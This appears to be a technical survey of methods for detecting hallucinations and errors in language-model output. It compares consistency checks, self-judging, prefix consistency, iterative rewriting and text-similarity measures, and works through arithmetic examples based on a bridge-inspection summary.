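When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, a model repeated the popular myth that it is about 10%. SelfCheckGPT asked the question again, mostly got the same figure, and gave the answer a low hallucination score of 0.2. MetaQA instead had the model judge paraphrases and negations of the claim. The model rejected the paraphrases and accepted most of the negations, which produced a score of 0.75.

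One negation had gone wrong. It stated that 90% of the brain is typically unused, which repeats the myth, and the model correctly rejected it. Because MetaQA had labelled the sentence a negation, the rejection counted in the myth's favour and lowered the score. The researchers acknowledge that double negatives of this kind sometimes occur. (Their example shows nine verdicts, which average 0.83. The reported 0.75 would require a tenth verdict that scored 0.)

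Perhaps the open question leads the model to repeat the figure people usually give, while asking it to judge a statement also leads it to draw on corrections people have written. If so, altering the answer may not matter much. The model rejected paraphrases of its own answer, so it might well have rejected the answer itself. The researchers did not test whether it would, so their results don't separate the effect of altering the answer from the effect of asking for a verdict.

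Tan and colleagues tested a plain verdict with their P(True) baseline, in which the model judges whether its own answer is correct and the tester reads the probability it assigns to "True". On errors that recurred in all 15 samples, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 and beat semantic entropy in seven of eight comparisons, but it did worse in all eight on errors that varied between samples. The two methods therefore tend to catch different errors, and a tester could use both. However, P(True) is not a black-box method, because it needs access to the model's probabilities.

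Asking a model to judge altered answers can't expose an error that the model repeats when it judges. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model will pass if it asserts the same falsehood under every rewording. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that paraphrasing makes this more likely, because a paraphrase of a mistake can preserve the mistake. They study the explanations that models write when repairing faulty programs. Their method, MetaReJ, alters the program instead of the explanation. Some changes keep the bug and others replace it with a different one. The model explains how to fix each altered program, then judges whether that explanation also applies to the original. It should answer "yes" if the bug is the same and "no" if it is different.

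On 1,756 hand-labelled explanations, MetaReJ had an average precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.64. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect detection, was only 0.39. These averages are consistent only if most of the explanations were wrong, perhaps three quarters of them. Flagging every explanation would then give a precision of about 0.75.

### What breaks when the answer is a page long

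MetaQA asks for short answers because long ones interfere with the later steps. The main difficulty is negation. The bridge summary claims that two piers have cracks and that the council may close the bridge in spring. Its logical negation is "at least one of these claims is false", which is true if either claim is wrong. But a model asked to negate a paragraph may well negate every sentence, and the result is false if any of the original claims is true.

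If a page makes ten claims and one is wrong, a judge that never makes mistakes will reject a paraphrase of the page, which scores 1. It will also reject the page with every sentence negated, which scores 0. The average is 0.5, the same as if nine claims were wrong. Using the logical negation of the whole page instead would raise the score to 1 for any error, but a single verdict would then have to cover all ten claims. With either kind of negation, rejecting the paraphrase doesn't show which claim is wrong.

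### MetaRAG splits the answer and adds a source

*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) splits the answer before altering it. The method is designed for chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question.

MetaRAG uses a model to extract every claim in a response as a separate sentence, without correcting any. For example, "Marie Curie discovered polonium and radium" becomes two claims. A model then writes two or five paraphrases of each claim and the same number of negations. The instructions forbid new information, so "Einstein was born in Germany" becomes "Einstein was not born in Germany" rather than "Einstein was born in Austria". A verifier checks whether the retrieved passages support each version, contradict it or do neither. The scoring is the same as MetaQA's,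 except that scores are averaged separately for each claim and the response receives the highest average.

Taking the highest score prevents the low scores of good claims from averaging out the high score of a bad one. If one claim in twenty scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the average would be only 0.05. But each extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm. If the verifier wrongly and independently flagged 2% of sound claims, it would flag about 10% of faithful answers with five claims and about 64% of faithful summaries with fifty.

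MetaRAG may also miss claims that the passages never mention, which Sok and colleagues label as hallucinations. The verifier should answer "not sure" to every version of such a claim, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. The threshold is also 0.5, and the paper says in one place that a score must exceed it for the claim to be flagged and in another that reaching it is enough.

MetaRAG was tested on 67 chatbot responses based on 23 internal documents. Of these responses, 31 contained hallucinations. In single runs of 26 configurations, F1 ranged from 0.819 to 0.939, compared with 0.63 for flagging every response. The top-scoring configuration in these runs caught all 31 hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged four of the 36 faithful ones, for a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 1. Over five repeat runs, its F1 averaged 0.911, while another configuration averaged 0.940.

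This result is strong, but it comes from only 67 responses, with a median length of about 83 tokens, which is a short paragraph. The researchers had edited some of the responses to add or remove unsupported details, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. They also picked the best configurations using the same responses, and they didn't compare MetaRAG with any other method, not even a check of the unaltered claims against the passages. The labels covered whole responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether MetaRAG identified the right claim.

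Checking longer texts would also use many tokens. The best configuration used about 29,000 tokens per run, largely because the verifier rereads the passages for every altered claim. For a summary with thirty claims and four versions of each, it would have to read the source 120 times.

The retrieved text gives MetaRAG's verifier evidence from outside the model's training, whereas a MetaQA judge relies on the same training that produced the answer. In an invented example from the MetaRAG paper, a chatbot states that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, while the retrieved passage advises against it in the third trimester. A model that had learned the wrong advice could still notice the conflict. However, the verdict concerns whether the answer is faithful to the passages, not whether it is true, so any mistakes in the passages carry over. A tester could check a summary against its source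 in the same way, or a later chapter of a story against earlier ones.

### Does a model agree with itself as writer and judge?

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines this kind of agreement formally. A model is consistent if the answers it can generate are exactly the answers it accepts as a judge. For example, when asked for a noble gas, it should be able to generate every answer it would accept and no others. The answers need not be true, so a model that both generated and accepted nitrogen could still be consistent.

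In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write something with a specified property and then judge whether their own text had it. They measured agreement between the two steps across 491 concepts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.89 when the models wrote one example of a concept and 0.60 when they listed several. It fell to −0.08 when they gave a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation and then judged whether the explanation was incomplete. The fault could lie in the writing or the judging, because the model may have failed to leave anything out. The result is still discouraging for summaries, where a judge may need to notice what is missing.

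The models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more mistakes from a set of clinician-confirmed errors, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam performance. Within a single model, however, agreement on a given concept did not predict whether the model made mistakes there. The study covered only ten models, so the finding is mainly a warning against choosing a model because it is consistent.

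A study using medical images suggests that models judge their own errors leniently. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models answer questions about scans and other images, then judge the answers in a fresh conversation. On average the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it, even though the researchers concealed where each answer came from.

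MetaQA's negations can offset only part of this. A general tendency to say "yes" raises p and q together, so it cancels out of the score. If a preference for the model's own answers persists after paraphrasing, it would raise only p and make wrong answers look more reliable.

Plausible errors, such as three cracked piers instead of two, are the hardest for a model to reject. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers showed a model wrong answers that it had not written. The model changed the answer 99% of the time when the wrong answer belonged to another question, 93% when it was on topic but clearly wrong, and 75% when it was plausible.

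Training the judge or adding a second model can improve error detection. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models verified their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. Tan and colleagues trained detectors on models' internal states, and adding a second model's states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Their method requires access to the internal states of at least one model.

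A black-box alternative is to ask a narrower question. Hiding the original answer and asking the whole question again helped little in the image study, because the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues then had a model look only for the visual detail that separated two competing answers, without seeing either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers the models had accepted and 12% of the correct ones. For the bridge summary, this would mean giving the model the engineers' report without the summary and asking how many piers have cracks.

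## Asking a model to continue or rewrite its own output

If a model continues or rewrites its own output instead of judging it, the tester can compare the new text with the original. The best evidence that this comparison exposes errors comes from maths and science problems, where long written reasoning ends in one short answer.

### Finishing the reasoning a second time

In May 2026, Iwase and colleagues published a test called *prefix consistency*, which cuts off the last quarter of a model's reasoning and has the model write it again. If the model reaches its first answer again, the method treats that answer as more reliable.

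Whether this works depends on two reproduction rates. Let r_C be the chance that the first answer returns when it was correct, and r_W the chance that it returns when it was wrong. Iwase and colleagues estimated both for five open models trained to reason in writing, with 9 to 120 billion parameters, on a set of olympiad-level science problems and three maths competitions. They used only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. In all 20 combinations of model and problem set, r_C was higher than r_W, but the gap varied widely:

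| Model and problem set | r_C | r_W | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 (maths) | 75.6% | 15.3% | 0.801 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.719 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 (maths) | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.669 |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.537 |

The last column follows from the other two. An answer either returns or doesn't, so many pairs of right and wrong answers tie, and counting each tie as half a pair gives

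AUROC = (1 + r_C − r_W) / 2

Prefix consistency helps tell correct answers from wrong ones only if the model reproduces the correct ones more often. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced nearly all its correct answers on AIME 2025, but also most of its wrong ones, so the score was less informative there than on the harder science problems. Prefix consistency still had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. The other scores compared included P(True) and several that, unlike prefix consistency, need the model's internal probabilities.

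Iwase and colleagues used the score to improve majority voting, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. Suppose four of six attempts end in 12 and the other two end in the correct answer, 15. A plain vote picks 12. After the cut, both attempts that ended in 15 do so again, but only one of the four that ended in 12 does, and the other three end in three new answers. In the weighting that helped most on the hardest problems, an answer gets a full vote if it appears in both versions of an attempt and an eighth of a vote if it appears in only one, so 15 gets two votes and 12 gets 1⅜.

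With just two possible answers and unlimited attempts, the weighted vote finds the correct one whenever its share of the first attempts exceeds r_W / (r_C + r_W). At GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science problems, that threshold is about 25%, while a plain vote needs more than 50%. In practice, the weighted vote mainly saved tokens. GPT-OSS-120B solved 34% of the science problems in a single attempt and 50% by plain voting, and the weighted vote nearly matched plain voting with about a twentieth of the tokens. The median saving across all 20 combinations was a factor of 4.6, with little or no saving where a single attempt was already nearly as accurate as a vote.

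The experiment doesn't show why correct answers return more often. Iwase and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models often arrive at an answer well before the visible reasoning ends, so the part the tester keeps may already contain the answer. The test would then partly measure how early the answer appears. The tester must also be able to see and cut the reasoning, which many commercial models hide.

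The results are easy to compare because the reasoning leads to one short answer, although Iwase and colleagues used a language model to recognise equivalent answers written in different ways. The final answer also depends on the steps before it, so finishing the reasoning again partly tests those steps.

A summary has neither advantage. If a tester cut the bridge summary after "piers", the model would continue from whatever number of cracked piers the first half gave, and the new ending about the closure would not depend on that number. A story's ending does depend on the earlier chapters, but a new ending that differs from the original is not evidence of an error, just as differences between two stories written from one prompt are not.

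### Putting an earlier answer in the prompt

In iterative prompting, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues introduced in 2024, the tester adds the model's whole earlier answer to the prompt, asks the question again, and measures how much the earlier answer influences the new one. The aim is to tell whether answers vary because the question has several good ones or because the model doesn't know the answer. The earlier answer should make little difference in the first case, but a model that doesn't know the answer has little else to go on and tends to repeat the one in the prompt.

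Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the score as the mutual information between the first answer x and the second answer y:

I = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the chance of getting answers x and y as a pair, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose a model asked to name a French coastal city answers Nice half the time and Marseille half the time. If it keeps that even split regardless of the prompt, each of the four pairs has a chance of 0.25 and I is 0. If it always repeats the answer in the prompt, only two pairs occur, each with a chance of 0.5, and I is ln 2, or about 0.69. You couldn't tell these two models apart by sampling repeatedly without the extra prompt.

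A stable error like the Sydney answer still scores 0, because first answers that don't vary can't make the second answers vary. Copying is also a problem, because if a model repeats whatever the prompt contains, the score equals the spread of its first answers and the second request adds no information.

Sharma and David adapted the method to programming. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an old model, write five programs for each problem, then put each program back into the prompt for another attempt. A checking tool grouped programs that behaved the same way. On easy problems, the method's score had a correlation of −0.22 with the share of tests a program passed, where −1 would be ideal. Comparing the programs without feeding any back gave a better correlation, −0.56. Sharma and David suggest this is because their problems were unambiguous, so there was little legitimate variation for iterative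 prompting to discount.

The calculation may also be wrong. In the paper's worked example, the mutual information is 2.18, but mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the first answers, which is below 0.01 for the probabilities given. If the same error affected the experiment, the weak correlation is not a fair test of the method.

Training can make a second pass more informative. Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues (2022), in *ZigZag*, give a neural network an extra input that can hold an answer. During training, this input contains either zeros or the correct answer, and the network learns to produce the correct answer in both cases by minimising

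L(M(x, 0), y) + L(M(x, y), y)

where M is the network, x the ordinary input, y the correct answer and L a penalty for errors. In use, the network makes a prediction y₀ = M(x, 0) and then receives that prediction back, which gives y₁ = M(x, y₀). The distance between y₀ and y₁ is the uncertainty score. The network has never seen a wrong answer in the extra input, so a wrong y₀ tends to produce an erratic y₁. On two standard sets of small images, the correlation between this distance and the true error was above 0.9.

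The formula allows the network to copy any answer it receives, which would make the distance zero every time. The high correlations show that the trained networks did more than copy. Ordinary language models don't have this training. Their prompts contain both true and false text, and users often want them to preserve it, so when a second pass leaves a text unchanged, the model may have only copied it.

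### Rewriting until the text stops changing

Most experiments that feed whole texts back to a model have asked whether the text settles, not whether it is right. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. The model had to improve the writing while preserving every claim and number, and each revision became the next input. They measured each change by the normalised edit distance,

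Δₜ = edit distance(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁) / length of the longer version

where Vₜ is the text after t revisions. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Δ measures how much the wording changed, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. Changing "two" to "three" in the bridge summary introduces a factual error but takes only 4 edits, and the longer version has 98 characters, so Δ is 0.04. The harmless change from "may close" to "is considering closing" takes 17 edits in 109 characters, so Δ is 0.16, about four times as high.

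Wu and colleagues counted a text as settled when Δ stayed below 0.02 and the word count changed by less than 3% in two consecutive revisions. By this standard, every abstract settled. At temperature 0, the average Δ fell from 0.0592 in the first revision to 0.0003 in the tenth, and texts began to meet the standard after an average of 1.38 revisions. At the default temperature they took 2.42 revisions, and the average Δ was well described by

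Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% with each revision. The second is a floor, at which about one character in 140 still changes.

At temperature 0, all 50 texts also reached an exact fixed point within ten revisions, but four of them changed again in the final revision. This could not happen if the model always gave the same output for the same input, so a revision that leaves a text unchanged is only one sample of what the model might do with it.

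The instructions to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary synonyms probably helped GPT-5.5's texts settle. A request to paraphrase calls for new wording every time, which may be why Wang and colleagues found texts alternating between two forms. On average, a paraphrase was 60% to 86% similar to the one two rounds earlier, depending on the model, with similarity measured as 1 minus the normalised edit distance. The alternation persisted when they switched at random between four prompts or rotated through four models. A tester who compared only consecutive versions would see continual change and miss that the text was going back and forth.

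A model's output can settle into repeated forms even when the prompt doesn't ask it to preserve the text. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked models to mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation by a conventional algorithm showed no comparable convergence. No program was more correct than another, so the repetition came from the models' bias toward certain forms rather than from convergence on a right answer.

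To check whether the revisions had done harm, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten of the abstracts. It rated the tenth revision best every time and gave all three versions full marks for technical fidelity. This suggests that careful revision can preserve meaning, although ten abstracts and one automated judge are a small test. The test doesn't show that the original claims were true, because nobody checked them against the papers.

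### What repeated rewriting removes

Under other instructions, models drop much of the original detail. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word invented news story through 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received only the previous version and a request to share its important parts. An average of 8.8 of the 26 facts and details they tracked survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of surviving details held steady, and the text shrank to about 50 words. The town's name always survived, but half the hedges and attributed claims were gone after one step. Quotations and percentages lasted little longer.

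The finished texts were stable and still fairly similar to the original, with an embedding similarity of about 0.78. But these stable summaries could leave out who had objected to a plan and why.

Repeated rewriting can also change how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a Claude 4.5 model made 20% of sentences from radiology reports sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the shift came in the first round. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that tentative texts became firmer and emphatic ones became softer. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to "mathematical fact", and ran each through 100 rewriting chains. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The two results are compatible, since *From 'May' to 'Is'* chose half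 of its radiology sentences because they contained hedges.

This loss isn't inevitable. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on a work brief containing twelve facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. Each model saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete brief. DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, kept at least 97.3% of the facts over six handovers in every format tested, from free prose to structured data. It kept all of them when told to write prose that preserved every fact, name and number. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61% to 82%. How much a text changes therefore depends heavily on the model and the instructions, so a tester can't assume that a fact was doubtful because it disappeared.

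### If every text settles

A test for errors has to distinguish accurate texts from inaccurate ones. Every abstract in Wu and colleagues' experiment settled, so a score that recorded only whether a text settled would be the same for all of them. Its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, however many abstracts contained errors.

The sweetener chains make the problem worse, because two texts that disagreed completely about the strength of the evidence ended up sounding almost equally sure. The final version therefore showed little about what the original had claimed. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which tests ways of reducing hallucination in industrial uses, similarly points out that two responses can become very similar while both leave out the same thing.

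If the loop includes a fact check, an output that stops changing is more likely to be accurate, but this still isn't proof. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier looks for false claims in medical answers and a model rewrites the answers until the verifier finds none. Between 85% and 95% of the correction loops converged, depending on the set-up. In an audit of 59 cases that had contained real hallucinations, the system corrected the answer cleanly in 38 and only narrowed the claim in another 8. Four corrections did new harm, and the rest were unresolved, resistant or mixed. The refuted claims in the final answers still included 49 genuine errors, 17 of which had been introduced by corrections. An answer can therefore stop changing because the error has gone, because the wording has become too vague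 to refute, or because the verifier missed the error.

How quickly a text settles may be more informative than whether it settles, because an accurate text might need fewer revisions than an inaccurate one. No published study appears to have tested this. Wu and colleagues recorded how quickly each abstract settled but had no measure of accuracy.

Their results give some reason to doubt that settling speed measures accuracy. At temperature 0, most texts settled after one or two revisions, which leaves little variation to rank them by. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 took slightly longer to reach an exact fixed point than those from 2025 (3.0 revisions against 2.6), but a change in writing style seems a more likely reason than a change in accuracy. A well-written false sentence needs no polishing, so it could settle at once. A model's own summary may also settle quickly because it already has the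 style the model tends to produce.

A tester can also change a fact deliberately and see whether the model restores it. Zeng's experiment comes closest to measuring this. After the third handover, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with another plausible name, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the brief on three more times. The wrong name survived in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and the true name survived in 86% to 100% of matching chains without the replacement. Within each format the two rates differed by only a few points, which gives an AUROC barely above 0.5 by the formula for prefix consistency. The survival of a name was therefore almost no evidence that it was true.

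Zeng also found no detectable loss among the other eleven facts when the name was wrong. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that one false statement makes the rest of a text unstable, although an error in a fact that other facts depend on might have a different effect.

But the model could not have corrected the name, because its only input was the previous message and nothing else in the brief implied who the correct person was. To restore a changed fact, a model needs evidence from its training, another part of the text or a source document. A tester can include the source document when resubmitting a summary.

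Suppose a tester altered every claim in a set of summaries, one at a time, and counted how often the model restored the original. Even with a source, the count would help to find errors only if the model restored correct claims more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues measured this difference for the final answers to maths and science problems. No published study appears to have measured it for the claims in a summary or a story.

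## How similarity between two long texts is measured

To find out whether a claim has survived a rewrite, a tester has to compare two texts that may share few words. Suppose the engineers' report says that two of the bridge's six piers have cracks, and a model summarises it three times:

- **A:** Inspectors found cracks in two of the six piers. The council may close the bridge in spring. Repairs would cost four million pounds.
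- **B:** Inspectors found cracks in three of the six piers. The council may close the bridge in spring.
- **C:** Two piers out of six have cracked, inspectors say. The council might shut the bridge this spring, and fixing it would cost £4 million.

B has the wrong number and omits the cost, while C gives the same facts as A in different words. A measure that tracked the facts would rate A as closer to C than to B, but several common measures rate it as closer to B.

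### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of measures designed to grade summaries against a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts all the words that two texts share, while ROUGE-L counts only the longest sequence they share in order, with gaps allowed. Either count converts to a score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the first text + words in the second)

A has 23 words and B has 17. They share 16 words, all of B except "three", in the same order. Both scores are therefore 32/40, or 0.80. C has 24 words but shares only 13 with A, 11 of them in order, so its scores are 0.55 and 0.47.

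Xiao and colleagues tested their consistency hypothesis with a similar measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. It is 13/21 (0.62) for A and B, and 12/31 (0.39) for A and C. The normalised edit distance used in the revision experiments has the same weakness.

### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings allow a tester to compare texts that use different words. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, a and b:

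cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The harmonic test's gamma is the sine of such an angle. A very crude embedding just lists how often each word occurs, so it can be worked out by hand. For A and B, a · b is 24 and the lengths are √31 and √25, so the cosine is 0.86. For A and C, it is 0.60. A trained embedding should do much better on C, because it gives "close" and "shut" similar numbers. But it will probably also give "two" and "three" similar numbers, because they appear in similar contexts.

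Some researchers rescale the cosine. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses (cos + 1) / 2, which runs from 0 to 1. On this scale, a cosine of 0.70 becomes 0.85 and a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a score.

BERTScore compares embeddings of individual tokens. It matches each token in B with the most similar token in A and averages those similarities to get a precision, P. Matching in the other direction gives a recall, R, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R). Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, "two" and "three" have a similarity of 0.9, and each of the six words in the sentence missing from B has a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest match. Then P is 16.9/17, or 0.99, R is 19.9/23, or 0.87, and the score is 0.93. Nearly all of the loss comes from the missing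 sentence. If B had included that sentence and had only the number wrong, it would have scored 0.996.

### Entailment and claims

An entailment test can separate a contradiction from an omission. If texts A and B give conflicting numbers and only A mentions the cost, neither entails the other because the numbers conflict. If B gave the same number as A, A would entail B, but B still wouldn't entail A because it omits the cost.

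The classifier normally returns the probabilities that the first text entails the second (p_e), contradicts it (p_c), or does neither. Bouchard and colleagues list three ways to turn these into a score. The probabilities below are illustrative and come from checking two of A's claims against B.

| Claim from A | p_e | p_c | Entailment, p_e | Non-contradiction, 1 − p_c | Contrasted entailment, p_e / (p_e + p_c) |
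|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two piers have cracks | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Repairs would cost £4 million | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

All three scores are low for the wrong number, but they differ greatly for the missing cost. The entailment score is as low as it would be for a contradiction, while the non-contradiction score barely drops. LUQ, a method for checking long factual answers, uses the score that contrasts entailment with contradiction.

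Claim matching applies this comparison throughout both texts. A makes four claims: the bridge has six piers, two of them have cracks, the council may close the bridge in spring, and repairs would cost £4 million. B makes three claims, two of which match A's. Applying the F1 formula to claims instead of words gives 4/7, or 0.57. All four of A's claims match C's, so that pair scores 1.

| Measure | A and B (wrong number, cost missing) | A and C (same facts, new wording) |
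|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Cosine of word counts | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Claim matching, F1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Entailment | In neither direction | In both directions |

The last two rows assume that the extraction and the entailment judgements are perfect. In practice, models do both and make mistakes.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, match claims in a more structured way. A program turns each summary into a set of relations, such as "Paris – is capital of – France". The Hamming distance between two summaries is the number of relations that appear in only one of them. If each claim in the bridge summaries were one relation, the distance between A and B would be 3. The wrong number adds 2, because "two have cracks" appears only in A and "three have cracks"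 only in B, and the missing cost adds 1.

Tomov and colleagues sampled 20 summaries of each news article and measured their spread as

Σ min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the share of summaries that contain a given relation. A relation found in 10 of the 20 adds 0.5, and one found in 19 adds 0.05. On average across four models, this score predicted the quality of news summaries better than the competing uncertainty scores did, although some of the quality measures also compared relations. The researchers also prove that the spread can never exceed the samples' average distance from the correct set of relations. A large spread therefore guarantees that the samples are, on average, far from correct. A spread of zero guarantees nothing, since all 20 could contain the same error.

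A tester can also show a model both texts and ask it to rate their agreement from 0 to 1. No formula sets the rating, and it depends on the question. If asked whether A and B cover the same topics, the model might reasonably answer 0.85, for example, but if asked whether any facts conflict, it should report that the texts differ on the number of piers.

### One wrong claim among twenty

Most of these measures end by averaging, which can hide a single error in a long text. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, and a second summary agrees with 19 and contradicts one. If agreement is scored as 1 and contradiction as 0, the average is 0.95. For a short answer with one claim, the same contradiction would give 0. A threshold that works well for short answers can therefore miss nearly every isolated error in a summary.

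High average accuracy can also obscure how likely a text is to contain an error. *Toward Epistemic Stability* points out that if each of ten items has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers say is untrue of language models, since one early misunderstanding can cause errors in everything that depends on it.

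One remedy is to report the lowest claim score, as MetaRAG does, which would be 0 for the 20-claim summary. A geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so a single 0 also makes it 0, but a score slightly above 0 lowers it much less. If the bad claim scores 0.1, the lowest score is 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.89 and the ordinary average is 0.96.

Bouchard and colleagues compared these options on long factual answers. Using the minimum instead of the average lowered the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The geometric mean was competitive with the ordinary average but beat it in only about a fifth of cases. However, they defined an answer's accuracy as the average over its parts, which favours a score that is also an average. They acknowledge that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters. But the minimum raises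 more false alarms on long texts, as with MetaRAG.

Reporting the claims separately avoids the choice. If readers see that 19 claims agree and that the summaries differ on the number of cracked piers, they know what to look up, which they couldn't learn from a score of 0.95 or 0. A tester who needs a single figure can count contradictions and omissions separately.

### Accurate summaries that look different

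The opposite failure occurs when two accurate summaries get a low score. If a document contains 30 equally important facts and each summary includes ten chosen at random, the summaries will share 10 × 10/30, or 3.3, facts on average. Claim matching will then give about 0.33 even though neither summary contains an error. Real summaries overlap more because some facts are clearly more important, but the problem remains when many facts are about equally important.

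Order affects some measures too. If the first two sentences of summary A are swapped, ROUGE-1 is still 1 because every word is still there. ROUGE-L drops to 0.65 because the longest sequence of words in the original order falls from 23 to 15. Differences in length also lower ROUGE-L. A 20-word summary whose words all appear in the same order in an 80-word summary scores 0.40. Bouchard and colleagues did not use cosine similarity or BERTScore to compare single claims with whole responses, because both measures are intended for texts of similar length.

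Counting only contradictions would stop these harmless differences from lowering the score. But two summaries with no facts in common would then get a perfect score, and a detail the model invented in one of them would go undetected because the other didn't mention it.

Bouchard and colleagues' results suggest that neither approach is always better. They had five models write biographies, drew ten more versions of each, and correlated the scores with accuracy. Correlations were 0.56 to 0.73 when the scores were based on whether the other versions entailed each claim, and 0.36 to 0.56 when they were based only on whether the other versions avoided contradicting it. On science and geography questions, non-contradiction scores were among the best, although correlations were generally weaker.

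### Length and input limits

Length can also distort the evaluation of an uncertainty score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC is misleading when length biases both the score and the correctness labels.

Suppose two accurate summaries both contain all 20 words of a reference in order, but one has 25 words and the other has 80. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.89 and 0.40. An experimenter who counts any score below 0.5 as an error would mark the longer summary wrong. An uncertainty score that simply rises with length would then have an AUROC of 1 on this pair, although neither summary contains a mistake.

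Santilli and colleagues found this kind of distortion when they tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets. They compared seven ways of labelling answers, and having a language model judge correctness was the least affected by length. Their finding is a reason to be cautious about results on summaries that rely on a ROUGE-L threshold, including those of Xiao and colleagues.

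Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that length bias persists even in uncertainty scores already adjusted for length. Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. In an invented example, the line is 0.3 + 0.001 × length in tokens. A 200-token summary with a score of 0.60 is 0.10 above its predicted 0.50, while a 400-token summary with a score of 0.65 is 0.05 below its predicted 0.70, so the shorter summary now ranks as more uncertain. The correction improved results on summarisation, translation and question answering. But if longer summaries do contain more errors, it removes some useful information along with the bias.

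Some comparison tools can't process a long text in full. BERT, the language model behind many of them, accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and software often drops the rest without warning. If two 2,000-token stories share their first 512 tokens, a tool that drops the rest will score them as identical even if their endings contradict each other. Newer embedding models accept much longer texts, but they still compress each text into a single list of numbers.

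*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tests a common way around the limit. For each sentence of a summary, a program uses embeddings to find the most similar sentences in the source. A factuality measure then scores the summary sentence against each of these source sentences, together with some of the sentences around it. The highest of these scores becomes the summary sentence's score, and the summary's score is the average over all its sentences.

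The amount of context can change the score considerably. When Mujahid and colleagues included two neighbouring sentences on each side instead of none, the average score for summaries of legal judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64 on the AlignScore measure, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 on SummaC-ZS. With an AlignScore threshold of 0.5, the average summary would fail without the neighbouring sentences and pass with them. On legal judgments and science fiction, summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source tended to score lower, possibly because no single passage contained all the evidence for them.

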